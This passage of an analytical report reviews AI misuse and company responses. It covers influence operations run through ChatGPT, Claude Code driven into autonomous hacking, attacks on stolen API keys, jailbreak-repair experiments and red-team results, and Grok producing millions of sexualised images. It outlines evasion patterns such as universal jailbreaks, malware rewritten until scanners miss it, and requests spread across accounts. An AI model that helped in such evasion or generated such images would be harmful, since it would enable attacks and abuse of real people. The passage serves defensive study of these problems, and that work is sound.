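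The Russian campaign around a supposed expert institute in Israel, which OpenAI exposed in August, reached the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had written only posts promoting the site. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that one of the listed authors had not known the institute was using her name, and that the institute rejected OpenAI's accusation. Such outside checks are rare, and this one was possible because the website was public.

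OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a more successful campaign. Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

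Little of the centre's public material came from ChatGPT. The operators mainly used the chatbot to write reports to an unknown superior, and sometimes to make fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that nobody had previously attributed some of this activity to Russia. The reports to the superior therefore exposed an operation that would have run much the same without AI. The publicity probably damaged it more than the account closures did.

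Inventing journalists is another old method. The same report covers an Iranian network that invented seven and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

### Returning after a ban, or using another model

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives the most detailed account of an operation returning after it was exposed. Stop News was a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, with websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, and a year later the company reported that it had banned new accounts that were trying to continue the operation.

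The operators now made relatively few images with ChatGPT and had it write video scripts instead. In some cases they also asked it for prompts, apparently to use with other companies' video generators. The French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, found that the campaign's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta exposed it. If VIGINUM based this on what the campaign published, the operators had not simply moved their image-making to another service.

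Stop News still had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seems to have had more than four retweets. Fifty videos on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Category Three to Category Two, but the original rating rested largely on partnerships with British websites that later research found were probably fictional, so the change does not show that the ban had worked.

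Stop News lost its ChatGPT accounts and some time. Unlike the Islamic State supporters whom Twitter suspended, it lost no followers, because its channels were on X, YouTube and TikTok, which OpenAI does not control. Scammers lose even less, and OpenAI reports that they "very often" try to restart after a disruption, with some changes to avoid detection.

Displacement can happen without a ban. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics, involving at least hundreds of staff and locally run AI models. If the user had not returned, OpenAI would not have learned that its refusal had failed to stop the campaign.

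Another case became visible because OpenAI and Anthropic both published their findings. OpenAI stopped an operation it called A2Z in 2024, and Anthropic exposed one that used Claude in 2025. OpenAI could tell from Anthropic's account that the same actor was behind both. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing ChatGPT, or may have used both from the start, in which case a ban by either company would have been less of a setback. OpenAI increasingly sees groups using several models. For example, one group of phishing operators asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

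However, alternatives do not always replace ChatGPT. The two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 used it to write about American AI even though Chinese models were available and OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI does not know why. If the campaigns preferred ChatGPT because it wrote better English, a ban would lower the quality of their work even if it did not stop them.

### From one autonomous operation to many

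Anthropic's reports describe a faster change, mostly in hacking. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can run commands itself instead of just suggesting them, to steal data and demand money for it. The criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity.

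In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored espionage group. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the group manipulated Claude Code into attacking targets around the world. Claude exploited weaknesses, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, while people stepped in only at a few key moments. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

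By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. Its cases include a Russian espionage group, criminals who sell stolen data and a French-speaking hacktivist. Software that reproduces much of the set-up is now publicly available.

This is good evidence that the method is no longer limited to one well-funded group, but weak evidence of how common it is, since one example from each class would make the statement true. In these cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

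Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's output to train another. Anthropic points to the safeguards on these models, which may well be the reason. But fewer people may have had access to them, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it found.

The Russian group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. GTG-20006 had automated its response to detection, using AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software and to rewrite it until they no longer did. Spies have long done this by hand, which gave defenders a pause after each discovery. Anthropic argues that attackers could now, "at least in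 theory", get around new detections faster than defenders develop them.

The group's automation responded to antivirus software rather than to Anthropic's monitoring. This makes a ban more useful in one way, because it cuts off access to the model that does the rewriting. But the group keeps its software, stolen data and written instructions for the agents, and could connect them to another model. How much the ban hinders the group therefore depends on how much worse the next-best model is, and that gap shrinks as open-weight models improve.

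### Stolen access keys

Some criminals largely evade bans by using stolen API keys. An API key is a kind of password that companies building on Claude use to connect to it, and it identifies the paying customer. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

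A third case shows how valuable this access has become. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies began attacking AI vendors, switching automatically to a victim's keys after stealing them. The criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all those attempts failed.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the account belongs to the victim. If Anthropic closes it, the victim loses the service and the attacker moves on to another key. Identity checks at sign-up do not help, because the attacker never signs up. A recidivism rate would not count the attacker's return either, since each new key looks like a different customer.

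Disabling keys quickly is more useful than banning accounts. An attacker who uses one key at a time needs about 17 a year if each lasts three weeks, and 365 if each lasts a day. Needing more keys deters attackers only if keys are hard to get, and Anthropic describes brokers and resellers who trade in them.

When someone uses a stolen key, its owner can notice and report it, whereas most chatbot misuse has no such witness. A customer who gets an unexpectedly large bill has good reason to complain and knows which company to contact. The hacktivist made complaints less likely by spreading the work over several keys, so that it blended in with their owners' own use.

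### What Google and Microsoft see

Google and Microsoft run AI services and also investigate attacks on other organisations, so they can come across an AI-assisted attack even if the attacker never used their models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) put more weight on productivity again, with gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use, based on misuse of Google's Gemini model and the work of Mandiant, Google's team for investigating break-ins.

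Google also announced in May that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google's early discovery may have prevented this. AI's role is uncertain because investigators who find a malicious program usually cannot see the conversation in which someone wrote it. AI providers can see the conversation but seldom see the attack. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* lists a later Google report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

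Microsoft was more restrained in April, when its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that attackers' objectives "haven't changed" but that AI lets them work faster and on a larger scale, typically with a person still involved. Its October annual report (Microsoft, 2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, says AI is speeding up both attack and defence. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, highlighted the automation of ransomware attacks as one of the changes the report describes.

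### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show a trend, so Anthropic also analyzed banned accounts in aggregate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose these from a larger set of accounts banned for the same reason because Anthropic knew enough about what each had done.

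They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, or about 17 observations per account. That average is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so each observation probably records that an account used a technique, regardless of how often.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 accounts, or 67%, used it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

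Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100 with three parts: how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. As they acknowledge, the score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

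The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, the increase is far too large to be chance, but several things other than more dangerous attackers could have caused it.

Better detection is one possible explanation for the rise in the share of serious attackers, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Suppose there were 200 serious attackers and 800 minor ones in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 100 of the serious attackers and 200 of the minor ones, so a third of the attackers it documents are serious. Its investigators then get better at recognising serious attackers and spend less time on the others. In the second half they document 160 serious attackers and 125 minor ones, and the share rises to 56%,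 although the number of attackers of each type has not changed.

Choosing well-documented accounts could have a similar effect. An agent that runs commands leaves a detailed record, whereas a few questions to a chatbot do not. If the records improved during the year, more accounts would have looked dangerous. Two results count against this. Better records should have revealed more techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both halves of the year. Accounts that used only the chatbot also had about the same risk scores as those that used Claude Code.

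The scoring may have changed too. The score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company builds from versions of Claude, so Claude probably influenced the scores even if people made the final assessment. If Anthropic updated those classifiers during the year, similar behaviour could have scored higher in the second half. Guru and colleagues found that removing one component of the score, the attacker's technical skill, left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, but that check would not reveal a classifier update that raised everyone's scores.

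A slightly stricter classifier could have raised the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would be enough.

Claude also improved over the year. The score includes the model's contribution, so the same criminal making the same request could score higher because Claude gave better help. That would be a real increase in danger, but one caused by Anthropic's new models rather than a worse group of users.

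Attackers' techniques appear to have changed less than the risk scores did. Account discovery, which attackers use to find valid accounts inside a network they have entered, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. As Guru and colleagues say, this is a shift towards later stages of an attack, but it is modest next to the 67% increase in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher. Lateral movement, the strongest marker of a risky account, cannot explain most of that increase. If each half of the year contained 416 accounts, the increase amounts to about 94 accounts, but only 54 used lateral movement in the entire year.

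So some of the rise is probably real, but the study does not show how much. It also does not support its claim that the number of hackers who use AI is growing, because Guru and colleagues chose how many accounts to include. Anthropic could test the scoring by mixing accounts from both halves, hiding the dates and having people score them again without the classifiers. Testing whether better detection explains part of the rise is harder, but Anthropic could run today's detection methods on any conversations it still has from early 2025 and see how many serious attackers it missed at the time.

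### Old methods done faster, or attacks by people who could not do them before

OpenAI's reports mostly support the view that AI makes old methods faster. Anthropic goes further and writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table shows when each company reached its conclusions and what it examined.

| Date | Company | Main subject | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
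| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Hacking and fraud | People with few skills carry out complex operations |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Hacking, scams and propaganda | Added to old methods, no novel abilities |
| Nov 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Hacking | No longer only a gain in productivity |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Scams and propaganda | Used together with traditional tools |
| Apr 2026 | Microsoft | Hacking | Same objectives, more speed and scale |
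| May 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Hacking | Industrial-scale use |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Mainly hacking | Autonomous attacks by every class of actor investigated |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Propaganda | Used alongside traditional tactics |

Publication dates explain only part of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI already disagreed in 2025, when their reports were published two months apart. But later hacking reports generally describe more automation than earlier ones, while OpenAI's conclusions about propaganda have hardly changed since 2024.

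How much AI helps depends more on the type of misuse. A propagandist mainly lacks an audience, which a chatbot cannot supply. A hacker needs many hours of skilled work, and an AI agent can now do much of it. Scams seem to fall in between, because a chatbot can keep up conversations with hundreds of people, but the scammer still has to attract them. In the Cambodian romance scam, paid advertising seems to have attracted many of them.

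The two companies' reports on hacking also differ. In OpenAI's 2025 cases, people asked ChatGPT for code and ran it elsewhere. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which can carry out the attack itself. OpenAI asked whether its model gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources, whereas Anthropic asks how much speed, scale and depth the AI added. If a criminal used AI to break into 17 organisations in a month with well-known techniques, Anthropic's test would show a large gain and OpenAI's would show none.

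OpenAI and Anthropic may also prefer the conclusions they report. OpenAI has an interest in showing that ChatGPT does not create new dangers, while Anthropic has long argued that AI is dangerous and needs careful handling. Google and Microsoft sell security services, which look more necessary as the threat grows.

Anthropic's cases support a weaker claim than its slogan. The people involved were mostly skilled already, and AI let a few of them do what used to take a large team. The Russian spies were professionals. A group in China that targeted about 50 organisations included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist worked alone but had built specialised tools.

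There is some evidence about how less skilled people misuse AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who held remote programming jobs under false pretences and seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. In the study of banned accounts, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. The gap is surprisingly small, but these figures count the techniques people used Claude for, not whether their attacks worked. To tell whether AI turns beginners into experts, researchers would need to know how often beginners fail with it, and a beginner's failed attack is unlikely to be notable enough for a threat report.

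## Experiments on repairing AI safeguards after misuse is found

Threat reports rarely show whether a fix worked, because a company can't tell a criminal who gave up from one who found another way to misuse the model. In experiments, researchers run the attacks themselves, so they can count how many succeed before and after a repair. Most of these experiments are about jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.

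### Repairing a filter from one example

Attackers have publicly broken some new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed in *Rapid Response* that providers prepare to repair safeguards quickly instead of relying on a perfect defence. They tested how much a provider can learn from a single jailbreak.

Researchers took three language models, including GPT-4o, and gave each a filter that checks a request before the model answers it. They then attacked the models with six known types of jailbreak and let the defender see one successful example of each. A language model made 1,000 attempts per type to imitate the example, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on ordinary harmless requests. They tested the retrained filter on new attacks of the same six types and on altered versions that the defender had not seen.

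Retraining cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. If half of each kind had succeeded before the repair, 0.2% of the familiar attacks and 3.2% of the altered ones would succeed afterwards. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still got through, compared with 1.3% when they used the imitations. A simpler repair, which searched requests for telltale text patterns, also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones than retraining did. Platforms had the same problem with slur filters once abusers began misspelling the slurs.

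Peng and colleagues call the increase in wrongly refused requests "minimal". They measured it on WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT that also supplied the harmless requests used in retraining. They acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned what WildChat requests look like. A chemistry teacher or a security researcher, whose questions look more like attacks, might have more requests refused than the test suggests.

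The altered attacks were also a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody studied the repaired filter to look for a way around it.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has tested its filters against people who were trying to get around them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and software varies them by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a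 new danger, the company can change the list and generate new training data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by a classifier, and offered up to $15,000 through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security researchers. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

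The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an additional 0.38% of real requests to Claude and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The best-known results, the strict prototype's resistance to 3,000 hours of human attacks and the later version's low refusal rate, therefore come from different systems.

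### The next generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a new round of attacks on a system of the earlier design. This time participants found four universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most or all forbidden questions in a field. Each produced answers to all eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's, and finding one took 27 hours on average. The earlier failure to find any had not shown that the design was secure, and the prototype may have held up partly because it was strict.

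Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the request and the answer together. This worked better but took more computation, so the company added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to that classifier. In the final version, the first check reads the internal activity Claude already produces while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation.

In the table, a weakness counts as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Computing use is relative to the earlier design.

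| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version has the best security record, but it also faced the fewest attempts, 198,000 over an estimated 1,736 hours. If it had been no better than the earlier design, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are better. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design, although the rewards and questions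 also changed between tests.

Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Outside experts later found some with automated tools and a great deal of effort, so how secure a system looks depends partly on who attacks it.

The final version costs 3.5% as much as the earlier safeguard. If the earlier safeguard still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final version would add about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement came before the new design. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share refused by mistake is below 0.05%.

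A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. This gives some protection against novices, who cannot tell which answers are wrong. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

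The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' safeguards by having experts attack them and recording how long they take to succeed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

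The expert used an already public weakness against the first system but needed a new technique for the second. The increase may therefore show that companies had fixed the known weaknesses. But it could disappear quickly if someone published the new technique. Other attackers might then need only minutes, until the company fixed the problem. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend for the whole industry.

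AI safeguards protect against some types of misuse much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so more capable models were not much better protected. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

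Companies differ just as widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with its automated tools. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. A skilled attacker could probably find one for less.

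All the weaknesses FAR.AI found were of known types that other companies already had defences against, so the obstacle was a failure to adopt existing defences. Uneven adoption also limits what one company's repair can achieve, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead.

### Repairing a model already in use

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair Fable 5, a model it had just released. Testers had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access because Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July.

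Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, similar to the result Peng and colleagues got for familiar attacks. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique, which are the harder test. It acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before but doesn't say how many more. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that blocked requests go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Wrongly blocking a request therefore inconveniences the user less than an outright refusal would.

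Anthropic also argued that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the change gave programmers a more intrusive filter and added very little safety. Companies need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify such a filter. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

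Repairs can also loosen a filter that blocks too much. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but published no figures on this. Overblocking is easier to notice than missed misuse because users complain when a model refuses a harmless question, but someone who gets help with a weapon doesn't.

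### What the experiments leave out

Real attackers keep trying, which raises their chance of success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with attacks from public competitions, found that in November 2026 a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success with Neon and a 25% chance with Astra. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better. If Google banned the account after five attempts, the chance with Neon would drop to 25%, but only until the attacker opened a new account.

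The repair also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. In the rapid-response experiment, the defender automatically received an example of every type of attack. Suppose attackers use ten jailbreaks equally often, and a provider notices six and cuts their success by 99.6%. Successful attacks would fall by about 60%. Making those six repairs perfect would hardly change the total, but noticing and repairing a seventh jailbreak would bring the reduction to about 70%. The reduction would be smaller if attackers switched to the jailbreaks that still work.

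Outside researchers could help providers notice more weaknesses in their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. About a month before their article appeared, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reports about hacking with Fable 5, but this does not help someone who finds a weakness in another company's model.

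Some misuse involves no jailbreak. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's 2025 report asked for components that looked harmless on their own. If a provider retrained its filter on those requests, the filter would start to block ordinary programming. If the developer had also spread the requests over several accounts, no single conversation or account would have looked suspicious. A provider would need to link the accounts and work out what the components were for, which none of these experiments tests.

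The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense when the attacker is a novice who needs reliable help with every stage of building a weapon. It is less suited to an expert who lacks one piece of information, since a narrow jailbreak may be enough. Peng and colleagues also think rapid repair may be inadequate by itself when a single answer can cause great harm, because the harm may come before the repair. Their experiment starts when the defender already has an example, so it does not measure how long it takes to find one.

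## Two cases in which AI companies changed course after harm

Experiments on repairing safeguards begin after someone has found a problem, but real incidents also show how long a company takes to notice it, work out what it means and act. Two recent incidents left a fairly detailed public record. In one, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok undress people in photographs. In the other, someone carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months after OpenAI had banned them from ChatGPT.

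### Sixteen days of Grok images

xAI owns X and makes Grok, which has a public account on X. A user can ask the account to alter a photo, and it posts the result where anyone can see it. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported, and users asked for women and children in bikinis or sexual poses. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation.

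By 3 January the complaints were international news. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the quote is poor evidence that anyone at xAI was fixing anything. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be punished as if they had uploaded it. X thus treated the problem as user misconduct, although its own product was making and publishing the pictures.

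The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. On 8 January (9 January in British accounts), X limited image generation on the site to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

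The detection lag, the time between the start of a misuse and an effective response, was therefore at least 16 days. The order of events suggests that xAI responded to outside pressure rather than to its own monitoring. It can't show whose pressure mattered most, because governments in India, Malaysia and elsewhere were also investigating and victims were complaining in public.

### How outsiders counted the images

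Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could do what they cannot do with private chatbot conversations and draw a random sample. CCDH, which had earlier studied threats on Facebook, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives the published totals:

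4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

4.62 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

With a sample this large, the 95% margin of error for the first figure is only about 30,000 images either way. The second figure is based on 101 cases, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes in labelling could matter more. CCDH used AI to help classify the images. If the software had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other pictures as a sexualised child, and nobody had corrected it, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. The 3 million figure depends more on the definition of a sexualised image. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position, and did not examine the original photos, the users' requests or whether the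 person had consented. Musk's picture of himself would count, and so would a holiday photo in which Grok had changed only the sky. The figure is therefore not a count of victims or of images made without consent, though many of the images clearly were.

Two other groups made their own estimates. The nonprofit AI Forensics used images that Bouchaud collected for *Grok Unleashed*. The Times ran two AI models over a larger set of images and checked a selection by hand.

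| | Dates of images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The three estimates are closer than they seem. Women made up 81% of Bouchaud's 53%, or 43% of all the images, which is close to the Times's 41%. The Times put the total for women at 1.8 million, and CCDH's figure for women was just under 2 million. Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million exists because the smaller figure covers only women and the larger one does not. The real number could be small only if three separate analyses were all wrong in the same direction.

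Early impressions of the scale had been far too low. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's average over 11 days was 190 a minute. Copyleaks had looked at only part of the output, before the peak, and had tried to count only nonconsensual images, so its estimate wasn't wrong. But it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge the urgency.

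Prevalence, the share of images that were sexualised, would not have shown the surge either. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. If the sexualised share stayed the same, the number of victims probably still rose many times over.

None of these estimates covers Grok's separate app and website, where the pictures are private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found the app had also produced sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, but nobody outside xAI can say how much.

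### Whether X's restrictions worked

Conger and colleagues found that limiting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. After the second restriction, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards or one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered the app or the website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* likewise reports that the app could still undress real people.

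X was also slow to remove sexualised images that Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 such images were still online a week after the sample period ended.

Later reports are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes explicit pictures that Grok still hosted in June, but hosting old pictures is a different failure from making new ones. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

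These tests show that some requests still got past the fixes, but none gives the share that did. A better test would send the same few hundred requests through X, the app and the website every month, using photos of consenting volunteers. It would be cheap, and xAI could have run it before the launch.

Regulators have been slower than X. In October 2026 Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, and in early December the European Commission's case was still open. Virginia and Oregon had sued over Grok's images of children by late November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

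### What xAI could have known before the launch

Very little about this misuse was new. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that apps that undress women in photographs had existed since about 2019. xAI had also launched a "Spicy Mode" for Grok in August 2025. A tester with a few photos could have found within an hour that the new feature would put real people in bikinis. Perhaps only the scale was hard to foresee, since it depended partly on Musk's posts.

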